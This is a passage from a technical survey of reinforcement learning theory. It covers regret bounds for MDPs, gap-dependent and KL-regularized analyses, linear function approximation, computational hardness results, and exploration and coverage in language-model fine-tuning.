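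Zamir and colleagues write that they formulated the problem and developed most of the proof ideas themselves. Two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and ChatGPT 6 Astra, helped them remove a factor of log H by putting the variance estimate inside the logarithm, and a factor of log S by using the stability lemma. The team also used the models to search the literature, improve the writing and check the proofs.

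### When the guarantees become useful

In the small example with constants set to one, the second term, H³S²A(log E)², is 400,000 × (log E)², or about 104 million after ten million episodes. An agent that collected no reward would lose at most 100 million in that time, so the bound is uninformative until just over ten million episodes. The √E term becomes the larger one only near three trillion episodes, when the guaranteed average regret is already about 0.0002 per episode.

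The 2023 bound of Zhang and colleagues has the fifth power of a logarithm under its square root, which makes it uninformative for short runs even though it has no second term. With constants set to one and δ ignored, the bound becomes informative only at eight billion episodes, where the logarithm is about 29 and its fifth power is about 20 million. Without the logarithms, it would become informative at 400 episodes.

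The table shows the average regret per episode that each bound guarantees in the small example, again with constants set to one. A dash means the bound exceeds 10, the most an agent can lose.

| Episodes | √(H³SA/E) alone | Zamir and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.06 | – | – |
| 100 million | 0.02 | 1.4 | – |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.02 | 9.1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 1.3 |

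The bound with a burn-in term becomes useful about 800 times sooner than the bound without one. The two are not quite equivalent, since Zamir and colleagues bound expected regret and Zhang and colleagues give a high-probability bound. Converting the high-probability bound to expected regret would only make its logarithms larger.

The real constants make both much weaker. With δ at 1%, the proof by Zhang and colleagues gives only the trivial limit of H per episode for roughly the first 94 trillion episodes of the small example. The smaller term in MORE-UCBVI's bonus has a constant of 4,096, which keeps every action's bonus above 270 in a run of a million episodes, even though no policy can earn more than 10. All the estimates therefore stay at their maximum, and the agent never learns to prefer one action to another. Zamir and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants and expect they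 could be much smaller.

For future work, they propose reducing the second term and removing the logarithm when the transitions are the same at every step.

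## Problems where regret grows more slowly than the square root, 2019 to 2026

In all the MDPs behind the lower bounds, one good action has an advantage slightly too small to detect in the time available. Wagenmaker (2024), in *A Theory of Active Learning in Dynamic Environments*, argues that a real problem is almost certainly easier than the hardest one of its kind. An algorithm that is optimal for the hardest problem can do arbitrarily worse than the best possible algorithm on the problem at hand. Regret can grow far more slowly than √E when the best actions are clearly better than the rest or when small errors lose almost no reward. In some other problems, regret still grows like √E, but the agent doesn't have to explore on purpose.

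### Clear gaps between actions

In an MDP, an action's gap in a given state is the total reward the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally from then on. An episode's regret equals the expected sum of the gaps of the actions the agent takes.

In a bandit, each inferior arm adds about (log E)/gap to the regret. The table compares this with √E for one inferior arm, with constants set to one.

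| Episodes | √E | (log E)/gap, gap of 0.5 | (log E)/gap, gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 18 | 9,200 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 28 | 13,800 |
| 1 billion | 31,600 | 41 | 20,700 |

With a gap of 0.5, the agent loses about 28 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 under √E. With a gap of 0.001, the logarithmic formula gives 13,800, although an agent that took the inferior action every time would lose only 1,000. At that gap, the formula drops below √E only after about 390 million episodes.

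It is harder to prove such a bound for an MDP, because the value of an action depends on later states that the agent is still learning about. Earlier logarithmic bounds relied on assumptions that make the agent visit every state often enough. Simchowitz and Jamieson (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, removed these assumptions for episodic problems. Their algorithm, StrongEuler, is a small modification of EULER. If transitions are the same at every step, its regret is at most of order

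H³ log E × (sum of 1/gap over all inferior actions + number of optimal actions / smallest gap),

plus a burn-in term. The sum and the count run over all combinations of state and action. The agent does not need to know the gaps, and StrongEuler also keeps the standard √E guarantee. A more general version of the bound puts actions with small gaps under a square root and the rest under the logarithm, whichever split gives the lowest total.

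### How small errors drop out of the sum

An optimistic agent takes an inferior action only if it overestimates that action by at least the gap. Part of the overestimate, which Simchowitz and Jamieson call the surplus, comes from the agent's uncertainty about the action itself. The rest is the average overestimate of the states the action leads to.

If the surplus is less than about gap/H, almost all of the overestimate must come from later steps. The proof then sets the surplus to zero and multiplies the later surpluses by about 1 + 1/H to compensate. Over a whole episode, the product of these factors is at most a constant.

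After n tries, the surplus is about √(variance/n), where "variance" refers to the reward and the next state's value. It falls below gap/H after about H² × variance/gap² tries. Since the sum of 1/√n over N tries is about 2√N, the surpluses until then add up to about 2H × variance/gap. The variance is at most about H², so this total is at most on the order of H³/gap. The logarithm comes from the size of the bonus.

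For any set of gaps, Simchowitz and Jamieson also constructed an MDP on which every algorithm with sublinear regret eventually has regret of at least about H² log E times the sum of 1/gap. In *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) closed most of the remaining difference between the upper and lower bounds with a new analysis of the MVP algorithm. Their upper bound has H² in place of H³ and applies when transitions differ from step to step.

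Such bounds can require many episodes to become useful. Suppose every gap is 0.5 in the small example with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. With constants set to one, the bound of Chen and colleagues falls below √(H³SAE) only after several hundred billion episodes. Most of the delay comes from the burn-in term, which is four million times log E.

For linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features, *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that expected regret must grow like log E, but cites high-probability bounds that do not contain log E.

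### Why optimistic algorithms still pay for the smallest gap

Optimal actions have a gap of zero, but overestimating one can make an earlier, inferior action look good. The proof therefore requires the surplus of every optimal action to fall to about the smallest gap in the MDP, divided by H. This adds a term of about S divided by the smallest gap to the regret bound, even if only one state has a gap that small. Simchowitz and Jamieson built an MDP on which all the optimistic algorithms known at the time incur this much regret.

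Suppose the agent can either take a certain reward of 0.51 or enter one of 20 rooms at random. In every room, one action gives an average reward of 0.5 and the other gives none. The only small gap is the 0.01 between the two options at the start. To reject the rooms, the agent only needs to know their average value to within 0.01. This takes about 10,000 visits in total and adds about 100 to the regret.

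An optimistic agent, however, adds a separate bonus in each room. As in Osband and Van Roy's example, these bonuses do not cancel, and they fall to 0.01 only after about 10,000 visits to each room. The agent therefore makes about 200,000 visits in total and loses about 2,000.

### Mistakes that make later choices irrelevant

The 2019 bound also counts distinctions the agent does not need to learn. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps*, give the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded intersection. A crash is then inevitable, and steering makes only a small difference to how bad it is. Learning to stop at the light takes few samples because the gap is large, and a car that stops does not need to learn how best to steer in the crash.

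In a simple version, stopping earns 0.501, while running the light earns 0.001 with the better steering and 0 with the worse. The gaps are 0.5 for running the light and 0.001 for the worse steering. The older bounds include both gaps, so they give a regret of about 13,800 after a million episodes, ignoring factors of H. But an agent that has learned to stop never reaches the steering decision, so it can keep its regret to about 28.

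Dann and colleagues replace each gap with a "return gap", which also takes into account what the agent must already have lost to get there. It is the larger of two numbers:

- the action's own gap;
- 1/H times the smallest expected loss, up to and including that action, among policies that can reach it after a mistake.

Actions that the agent can reach only by playing optimally do not contribute to the bound. The new bound applies to the existing StrongEuler algorithm, so that algorithm was better than its original guarantee showed.

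The return gap does not solve the problem of the 20 rooms. In separate work that year, Xu, Ma and Du largely avoided this problem by eliminating inferior actions instead of relying on optimism, but their bound includes a factor of H⁵. Dann and colleagues also showed that, even when the outcome of every action is certain, an optimistic algorithm can lose about S times as much as necessary if several policies are optimal.

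### Predictable environments

Regret can also be low because outcomes vary little, as the variance-based bound for EULER already shows.

Chen and colleagues combined variance with gaps, so that a small variance can replace H² in the logarithmic bound. They use the largest expected total variance over an episode, given that the episode passes through a particular state, however rare that state is. They proved that a bound of this kind has to include rare states, even when the average variance over all episodes is close to zero.

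Suppose an agent reaches a noisy state in one episode in a thousand. The state contributes little to a √E regret bound, because √(E/1,000) is only about 3% of √E. It contributes a much larger share to a logarithmic bound. Over a billion episodes, the agent reaches the state a million times, and the logarithm of a million is two thirds of the logarithm of a billion. In the long run, a rare state adds nearly as much regret as a common one.

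### Small errors that cost their square

Regret can grow more slowly when an agent chooses a setting on a continuous scale, such as the opening of a valve, than when it chooses between separate options. Near the best setting the reward curve is almost flat, so an error of 0.1 in the setting might reduce the reward by 0.01, and an error of 0.01 by only 0.0001. If the agent has estimated the best setting to within 1/√n after n episodes, it loses about 1/n in the next one. Over a million episodes, these losses add up to about 14, whereas losses of 1/√n, as when an agent picks a separate option that is worse by that amount, add up to about 2,000.

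Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, use this effect for systems that move continuously under the agent's control and random noise. Each episode lasts a fixed time T, and the agent makes a decision every δ units of time, for a total of H = T/δ decisions. Ordinary bounds grow with H. The closest earlier guarantee contains a factor of H⁴, so halving δ makes that factor 16 times as large, even though the episode lasts just as long.

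An action that lasts only δ can change the outcome by only about δ. The proof uses this at each stage:

1. After k episodes, the error in the estimated slope of the value with respect to the action is about δ/√k.
2. The loss from one decision is about the square of this error divided by the curvature. The curvature is proportional to δ, so the loss is about δ/k.
3. The T/δ decisions in an episode together lose about T/k.
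4. Summing T/k over all episodes gives T log E.

The regret bound therefore stays logarithmic no matter how often the agent acts. Its constant factor can grow exponentially with T, and Blanchet and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in any guarantee that covers their whole class of problems.

For systems whose average motion depends linearly on unknown parameters, they also give a complete algorithm with regret of order log E × log log E. The algorithm always follows the policy that looks best, so the proof needs such policies to keep producing data informative enough for the error to shrink like 1/√k. The regret compares the agent only with the best policy for the version of the system divided into steps of δ, so it leaves out any loss from using that version instead of the continuous one.

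### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A similar effect occurs when the agent's objective includes a penalty for changing its behaviour too much. Developers commonly fine-tune language models with an objective of the form

expected reward − (1/η) × KL(policy, reference policy).

The reference policy is usually the model before fine-tuning, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it. A small η means a strong penalty. The best policy under this objective is the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by e^(η × reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

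Suppose two arms have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference policy picks them equally often. At η = 1, the best policy picks the better arm 69% of the time. If the agent underestimates that arm's average reward by 0.1, it picks the arm 67% of the time and loses only about 0.0011 under the penalised objective. With an error of 0.01, the loss is about a hundredth of that.

Earlier analyses mostly treated KL-regularized learning like ordinary reinforcement learning and obtained √E bounds. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first logarithmic regret bounds, for both contextual bandits and MDPs. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, then proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for multi-armed bandits. The regret is at most about ηA(log E)²,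 and at least about ηA log E on the hardest problems.

These figures measure regret against the best policy under the penalised objective. In the two-armed example, that policy has zero regret by this measure, but it loses 0.25 in reward per round compared with always picking the better arm, and 248,000 over a million rounds. An algorithm with a logarithmic bound on penalised regret can therefore still have very large ordinary regret.

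Weakening the penalty brings penalised regret closer to ordinary regret, but the logarithmic rate then disappears. Ji and colleagues show that once η, which rises as the penalty weakens, exceeds √(E/A), the regret is again of order √(AE). With four arms and a million rounds, this happens at η = 500. If the reference policy picks all four arms equally often, the best penalised policy can then lose at most (log 4)/500, or about 0.003, per round in ordinary reward. The total is about 2,800, close to the 2,000 given by √(AE). The logarithmic rate comes from changing what counts as a loss and does not make the best arm easier to find.

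### Why sampling needs no exploration

Zhao and colleagues and Ji and colleagues use optimism, but *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that an agent can have logarithmic regret without it. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgements supply the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal picks each action with a probability between e^(−η) and e^η times its reference probability. An agent that follows its current estimate therefore keeps trying every action the reference policy takes. The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty weakens and η grows, because the bound contains a factor of e^(2η), which is about 22,000 at η = 5.

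Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration*, study the same idea without a reference policy. The agent has to pick each arm with a probability proportional to e^reward, which is useful when variety matters, as in recommending advertisements. Every arm has a positive probability, so the agent has to keep picking them all anyway. The paper's algorithm achieves the best possible rates with little or no additional exploration.

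How fast regret grows depends on how one measures distance from the target. Under total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, cumulative regret grows like √E. Under KL divergence, which for small errors is roughly the square of total variation, it grows at most logarithmically. Exploration becomes necessary again as the target concentrates on the best arm, because the problem then turns into an ordinary bandit.

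### Environments that reveal the alternatives

A shop's daily stock order does not influence how many customers come. If the shop knows its prices and costs, it can calculate from yesterday's demand what any other order would have earned, so it never has to place a bad order to find out.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, analyse problems of this type. In an exogenous MDP, part of the state, such as the stock level, responds to the agent's actions. The rest, such as demand, changes at random regardless of what the agent does. The agent estimates how demand changes from day to day, plans as if the estimate were exact, and follows the resulting policy. Its regret is at most of order

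H² × (number of demand levels) × √E.

This bound still grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but it doesn't depend on the number of stock levels or possible orders. Suppose there are 100 stock levels, 5 demand levels, 100 possible orders and 10 steps per episode. With constants set to one, the bound is 500,000 after a million episodes. The standard bound √(H³SAE), with 500 states, is about seven million.

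The usual proof fails here because a greedy agent's estimates may be too low, and it may never try the best policy. Liang and colleagues compare the agent's actual path with the path the best policy would have taken under the same demand. The errors for both paths depend only on how often the agent has seen each demand level, regardless of what it ordered.

The agent must know exactly how its actions affect the stock and the reward, and it must observe demand directly. A shop that records only its sales fails the second condition, because when it sells out, it cannot tell how many customers left with nothing. Liang and colleagues prove that if the reward or the effect of actions is unknown, pure exploitation can have regret proportional to E, because the agent may settle on a poor action and never see the results of the others.

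### When low regret delays finding the best policy

Even an algorithm with very low regret may take a long time to identify the best policy. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, show this with an MDP that has two decisions. The better first action leads to a rare state with small probability p and otherwise to a common state, while the worse one always leads to the rare state. The agent has to learn the best action in both states.

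Suppose p is 0.001 and the two actions in the rare state differ by 0.1. Telling them apart takes about 100 visits, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent with low regret nearly always takes the better first action, so it needs about 100,000 episodes to collect those visits, while an agent that deliberately takes the worse first action needs about 100.

Waiting is sensible for an agent designed to keep its regret low. Choosing wrongly in the rare state loses 0.001 × 0.1 per episode on average, or about 10 over the 100,000 episodes. If the worse first action loses 0.5 each time, taking it 100 times loses 50.

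For the same reason, the rare state matters in this example only if the final policy has to be within 0.0001 of the best. Wagenmaker and colleagues give another family of MDPs in which a low-regret algorithm needs at least about S/ε episodes to find a policy within ε of the best. Their algorithm, MOCA, finds the best policy in a number of episodes that depends on S but not on ε, so its advantage grows without limit as ε shrinks.

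Turning a low-regret algorithm into a PAC one is still optimal on the hardest problems, but it can waste this much time on easier ones. Optimistic algorithms designed for PAC guarantees have the same weakness, because they too mostly take actions that might be optimal.

MOCA works backwards from the last step and treats each state as a separate bandit. To reach the states it still has to learn about, it runs EULER with the real reward replaced by an artificial reward of 1 for visiting them. The agent will therefore take an action already known to be bad if it leads somewhere informative. In the example with the rare state, this gives up about 50 in reward and saves nearly 100,000 episodes.

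## Very large state spaces and language models, 2019 to 2026

A robot whose camera has just 100 black-or-white pixels can see 2¹⁰⁰ different images, or about 10³⁰. If each image is a state and the robot has 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the standard bound √(H³SAE) exceeds the total reward available for the first 5 × 10³¹ episodes. A better algorithm would not help much if every episode started with a random image and the images had nothing in common, because the robot would face a new, separate problem nearly every time. It can learn only if experience in one state is informative about others.

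### Linear MDPs

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes each action in each state with d numbers, called features, which the agent knows. Suppose the robot drives over 10 types of ground, and the features give the share of each type under its wheels, such as 70% gravel and 30% ice. Each type has its own average reward and next-state probabilities, which the robot doesn't know. In a linear MDP, an action's average reward and next-state probabilities are the averages of the values for each type, weighted by the shares. The general definition also allows features that are not shares.

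At each step of the episode, driving on each of the 10 types of ground, such as pure gravel or ice, leads to its own expected total reward. The value Q of any action is the same weighted average, taken over these 10 numbers. The robot has to learn only these 10 numbers per step, even though each type of ground has its own probability for each of 10³⁰ images.

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, LSVI-UCB, combines least-squares regression with the bonuses of UCBVI. In each episode the agent does the following:

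1. Starting from the last step, it finds the d weights that best predict, for all its past visits at that step, the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
2. It adds a bonus of β/√m to each action's predicted value, where β is a constant and m is the effective number of times it has tried something similar. No estimate may exceed H.
3. It plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest estimate.

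The effective number m depends on features, so an action can have a small bonus even if the robot has never seen the current image. If the robot has driven on pure gravel 400 times and on pure ice 4 times, m is about 400 for gravel and 4 for ice. For an even mixture of the two, m is about 16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the ice.

The regret is at most of order √(d³H³T), or √(d³H⁴E), regardless of the number of states and actions. When d and H are both 10, this bound is below the total available reward only after more than 100,000 episodes. After a million episodes, it gives an average regret of about 3.2 per episode.

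*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) improved the bound to d√(H³E), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. With the same d and H, its burn-in is at least 10¹⁴ steps. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reaches the same rate with another computationally efficient algorithm. Ignoring burn-in, this rate gives an average regret of 0.32 after a million episodes. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that even the original LSVI-UCB has logarithmic regret if the gap between the best action and the others has a positive minimum.

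An ordinary MDP is also a linear MDP, with one feature for each combination of state and action. The small example with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 features, and the LSVI-UCB bound for it is about 126 times the standard bound. Features help only when there are far fewer of them than combinations of state and action.

The features also have to describe the transitions accurately. If the true transition probabilities differ from linear ones by up to ζ in total variation, the bound of Jin and colleagues has an extra term of ζdH²E. This term grows in proportion to E, so the guaranteed average regret no longer goes to zero. With d and H at 10, an error of 1% allows an average loss of 10 per episode, the maximum possible reward, and an error of 0.01% still allows 0.1. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a neural network can create misleading confidence.

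### Bellman rank and its successors

Theorists then looked for a more general property that makes a large problem learnable. Suppose the agent has a list of candidate value functions, one of which is correct. A candidate's Bellman error is the difference between the value it gives an action and the sum of the reward and the value it gives the next state. The correct candidate's error averages zero everywhere, but a wrong candidate's error may also average close to zero in the states the agent has visited so far.

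Jiang and colleagues introduced the Bellman rank in 2016. It is defined using a table of average Bellman errors at a given step, with a row for each policy the agent could use to reach that step and a column for each candidate. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. If the rank is 10, a candidate with no average error under 10 suitable policies has none under any policy.

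Their algorithm, OLIVE, runs the policy of the remaining candidate that predicts the most reward. If the policy earns less than predicted, the candidate must have a Bellman error at some step, and the agent discards every candidate with a large error there. A low Bellman rank limits how often this can happen. Jin and colleagues note that a linear MDP has Bellman rank at most d, but that OLIVE is not computationally efficient in general and has no √E regret bound.

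The Bellman eluder dimension, from 2021, does lead to a √E bound. It is the length of the longest series of tests in which each test can still expose an error that all the earlier ones missed. The matching algorithm, GOLF, keeps every candidate that fits the data and acts on the most optimistic one. Its regret is about

H × √(dimension × log(number of candidates) × E).

GOLF requires the list of candidates to be complete, meaning that if the agent uses any candidate's values for the next step to compute the values one step earlier, the result is also on the list. Steier notes that this is rarely possible to check in practice.

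*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) adapts the dimension to problems where rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. Its example is a combination lock that clicks, sometimes too faintly to hear, when every digit up to that point is correct. A lock with 10 wheels of 10 digits each has 10 billion complete histories, all of them separate states if the agent treats each history as its own state. A regret bound based on the new dimension can be exponentially smaller than one based on the number of histories, and it still grows like √E.

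The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and three colleagues proposed in 2021, compares what the agent loses in an episode with what it learns. The agent chooses a policy that keeps

regret − γ × information gained

as low as possible in the worst plausible model, where γ is the price it puts on information. In many problems this lowest value is about D/γ for some number D. For a bandit, D is roughly the number of arms. If the agent can gain at most I units of information in total, its regret over E episodes is at most about DE/γ + γI. Setting γ to √(DE/I) makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then of order √(DIE). The coefficient also gives lower bounds, so a large one means that the problem is hard for every algorithm.

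### When good features still require exponentially many episodes

In a linear MDP, the value of *every* policy is linear in the features. A weaker assumption is that only the optimal action values, Q*, are linear. Knowing Q* is enough for an agent to act optimally.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) reviews results showing that it is not. With a small, fixed number of actions, a polynomial number of samples is enough. With more actions than features, the number can become exponential. If the optimal state values V* are linear too, few samples suffice for any number of actions, but the known method requires the agent to know the features of every state in advance. If there are many actions and the agent sees a state's features only when it samples that state, it may again need a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and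 H.

If each episode had only one step, linear rewards would be easy to learn, because the agent could find all d weights by repeating d well-chosen actions enough times to average out the noise. The hard problems have many steps, and each wrong action shrinks the remaining reward. By the end, the reward is so small that the agent almost always sees zero and has nothing to fit the weights to.

A learner that rules out one action also learns little about the others, because a space with many dimensions contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. In 1,000 dimensions, one can choose six million directions so that the cosine of the angle between any two is at most 0.25. These lower bounds come from the learner's lack of information and do not depend on any unproved assumption about computation.

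### When few samples suffice but computation is hard

Kane and colleagues also proved that an agent can have enough information and still be unable to use it in a reasonable time. In their problems, Q* and V* are both linear, and there are only two or three actions. The rewards are random, but taking an action in a given state always leads to the same next state.

Kane and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. Given a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. They turn the list into an MDP whose states are assignments. At each step the agent sees a clause that its current assignment violates and has to flip one of the three variables. The solution satisfies this clause, so the current assignment must have the wrong value for at least one of the three, and flipping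 that variable brings the agent closer to the solution. Reaching the solution earns a large reward. If the agent runs out of time, it gets a reward with such a small probability that it will almost certainly see only zeros.

The optimal value depends on how many variables are still wrong. If true and false are encoded as 1 and −1, this count is linear in the entries of the solution, so a polynomial in the count is linear in *products* of those entries. These products serve as the unknown weights. The features depend only on the clauses and the agent's past actions, so the agent can see them without learning the solution.

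An agent with unlimited computing power could collect the clauses and try every assignment. But an agent that found a good policy in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Kane and colleagues conclude that no such agent exists unless NP = RP, meaning that randomised algorithms can quickly solve every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Few researchers believe this. The result requires random rewards, because with fixed rewards an older algorithm solves these problems in time proportional to dH.

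### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave a much stronger lower bound on running time for the three-action version. Ignoring logarithms, the time must be exponential in d^(1/4) or H^(1/4), whichever is smaller. Their proof assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The 2022 paper has a separate quasi-polynomial bound that relies on the same hypothesis. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

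In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) time, and the exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model found. Both algorithms are deterministic, so they refute the randomised hypothesis too.

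The two bounds that relied on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support. They may still be true, since, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. A weaker assumption might be enough to restore the 2023 bound, because the new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a factor of log n and the bound already ignores any fixed power of the logarithm. If 3-SAT needs time 2^(n/(log n)^c) for some fixed c, the same construction gives almost the same result, but nobody has proved that 3-SAT needs this much time.

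*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) also uses the randomised hypothesis, so the same applies to any of its results that depend on it.

The 2022 result based on NP ≠ RP is unaffected, because the new running time is still far greater than any polynomial. Fortnow lists P versus NP among the problems AI has not solved in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a November 2026 post on Computational Complexity. The refutation doesn't make learning faster in practice either. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to trying every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can store.

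### Comparing the theory with deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent policies or values, and most of its algorithms explore at random. Random exploration takes exponentially long in the worst case, yet these algorithms often work. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) tests which theory best predicts when they work.

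Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen game collection and 33 on small grid worlds. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps, and some environments have tens of millions of states. A program listed every state, reward and transition, so the researchers could calculate the optimal policy and each theoretical bound exactly. They then trained PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, for up to five million time steps in each environment.

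Bounds for algorithms with bonuses are far too large to explain PPO's successes. With S = 10 million states, A = 10 actions and H = 100 steps per episode, the bound for R-max in deterministic environments is SAH, or 10 billion steps, which is 2,000 times as many as PPO trained for.

A much simpler property was a better guide. In about two thirds of the environments, an agent acts optimally if it always chooses the action that would collect the most reward if every later action were completely random.

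| Environments | PPO finds an optimal policy | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Best action under random play is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO therefore solved 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the observation into an algorithm called GORP. At each step of the episode, the agent tries every sequence of k actions m times, acting randomly after each sequence until the episode ends. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence. This takes at most H × A^k × m runs of H steps each. The effective horizon is k + log_A(m), so the total is at most H² × A^(effective horizon) time steps.

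With 4 actions, 100 steps, k = 1 and m = 64, the effective horizon is 4 and GORP needs about 2.6 million time steps, compared with about 8 × 10⁶¹ in the worst case for a deterministic environment of this size. The combination lock is an example of the worst case. The right digit is the best one under random play, but on a lock with three wheels and four digits per wheel, random play after the right first digit opens the lock only once in 16 tries. The agent needs about 16 runs per digit to identify the right one, so the effective horizon is 3, the full length of the episode.

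In most of the 155 environments, the effective horizon is much shorter than the episode. The effective horizon predicted the training times of PPO and of DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, better than earlier bounds on all four measures Laidlaw and colleagues used. GORP found an optimal policy faster than DQN in more than half of the environments.

The study covers only deterministic environments, where an agent can memorise a sequence of actions. In a 2024 follow-up, Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and Banghua Zhu extended the idea to random environments with an algorithm called SQIRL, which explores at random and then uses regression to plan a few steps ahead.

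Unlike the earlier bounds in the comparison, the effective horizon depends on both the reward and the starting policy, so it can also predict how much it helps to start from a pretrained policy instead of a random one.

### Coverage in language models

A language model writes an answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. With 50,000 possible tokens and answers of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers. Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, compares finding a good outcome among so many to finding a needle in an exponentially large haystack. The transitions are known, since each token is added to the end of the text. Only the reward is unknown, so one can treat the problem as a contextual bandit in which each complete answer is an arm.

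A pretrained model already gives most of its probability to sensible text, so training does not start from random tokens. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses a coverage coefficient to measure how much this helps. The coefficient is the largest ratio, across all answers, of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model. If the best policy always gives a certain proof and the starting model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is at least 10,000. It is roughly the number of answers that must be drawn from the starting model before a good one appears, so a high coefficient means poor coverage.

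The best policy here is the one that maximises the KL-penalised objective, which has logarithmic regret in simpler settings. With rewards between 0 and 1, this policy raises any answer's probability by a factor of at most e^η over its value in the starting model. The coverage coefficient is therefore at most about 148 at η = 5, but it can reach about 485 million under the weaker penalty of η = 20. A strong penalty guarantees good coverage by ruling out policies that are far from the starting model.

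Foster and colleagues separately count the answers that a person or an automatic checker has to rate and the answers that the computer has to draw from the model. They assume that, up to a normalising constant, the log-probability of each answer under the new policy differs from its log-probability under the starting model by a linear function of d features.

Online DPO, a common training method, draws two answers from the current model, has them rated and adjusts the model towards the better one. On some problems it needs at least as many ratings as the coverage coefficient, because it does not deliberately explore unusual answers. XPO adds an exploration bonus to the training objective and needs only about d²/ε² ratings to get within ε of the best policy. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1 this is 10,000, even if the starting model gives a good answer only once in a billion tries. But the bonus makes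 the objective hard to optimise, and no polynomial-time method is known.

Deliberate exploration can therefore keep the number of ratings low even when coverage is poor, but Foster and colleagues proved that it cannot do the same for computation. On the hardest problems, any algorithm that works by drawing answers from the models must draw about as many as the coverage coefficient. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this minimum while needing few ratings. It draws many answers from the starting model and uses them to narrow the search to a manageable set.

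They also argue that changing the training objective, as XPO does, is not enough. An algorithm that uses few ratings and explores only with policies of the assumed form cannot always run in polynomial time, even when coverage is good. This conclusion concerns running time, so it depends on any complexity assumption behind it.

Coverage improves if the agent can explore in the middle of an answer. Suppose a good answer has 100 tokens and the starting model gives each correct token a probability of one half. The chance of producing the entire answer is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the coefficient is about 10³⁰ for complete answers but only 2 for a single token. Foster and colleagues show that an agent can benefit from the smaller coefficient if it can return to any partial answer and continue from there. The result further assumes that the optimal values of partial answers are also linear in known features.

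### New behaviour or sharper behaviour

Ordinary training can reinforce only the answers that it samples. If the starting model solves a problem once in a million attempts and training draws 100,000 answers to it, the chance that the right answer appears is less than 10%. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new or only makes their existing good answers more frequent, an effect called sharpening.

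The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models did better when k was large.

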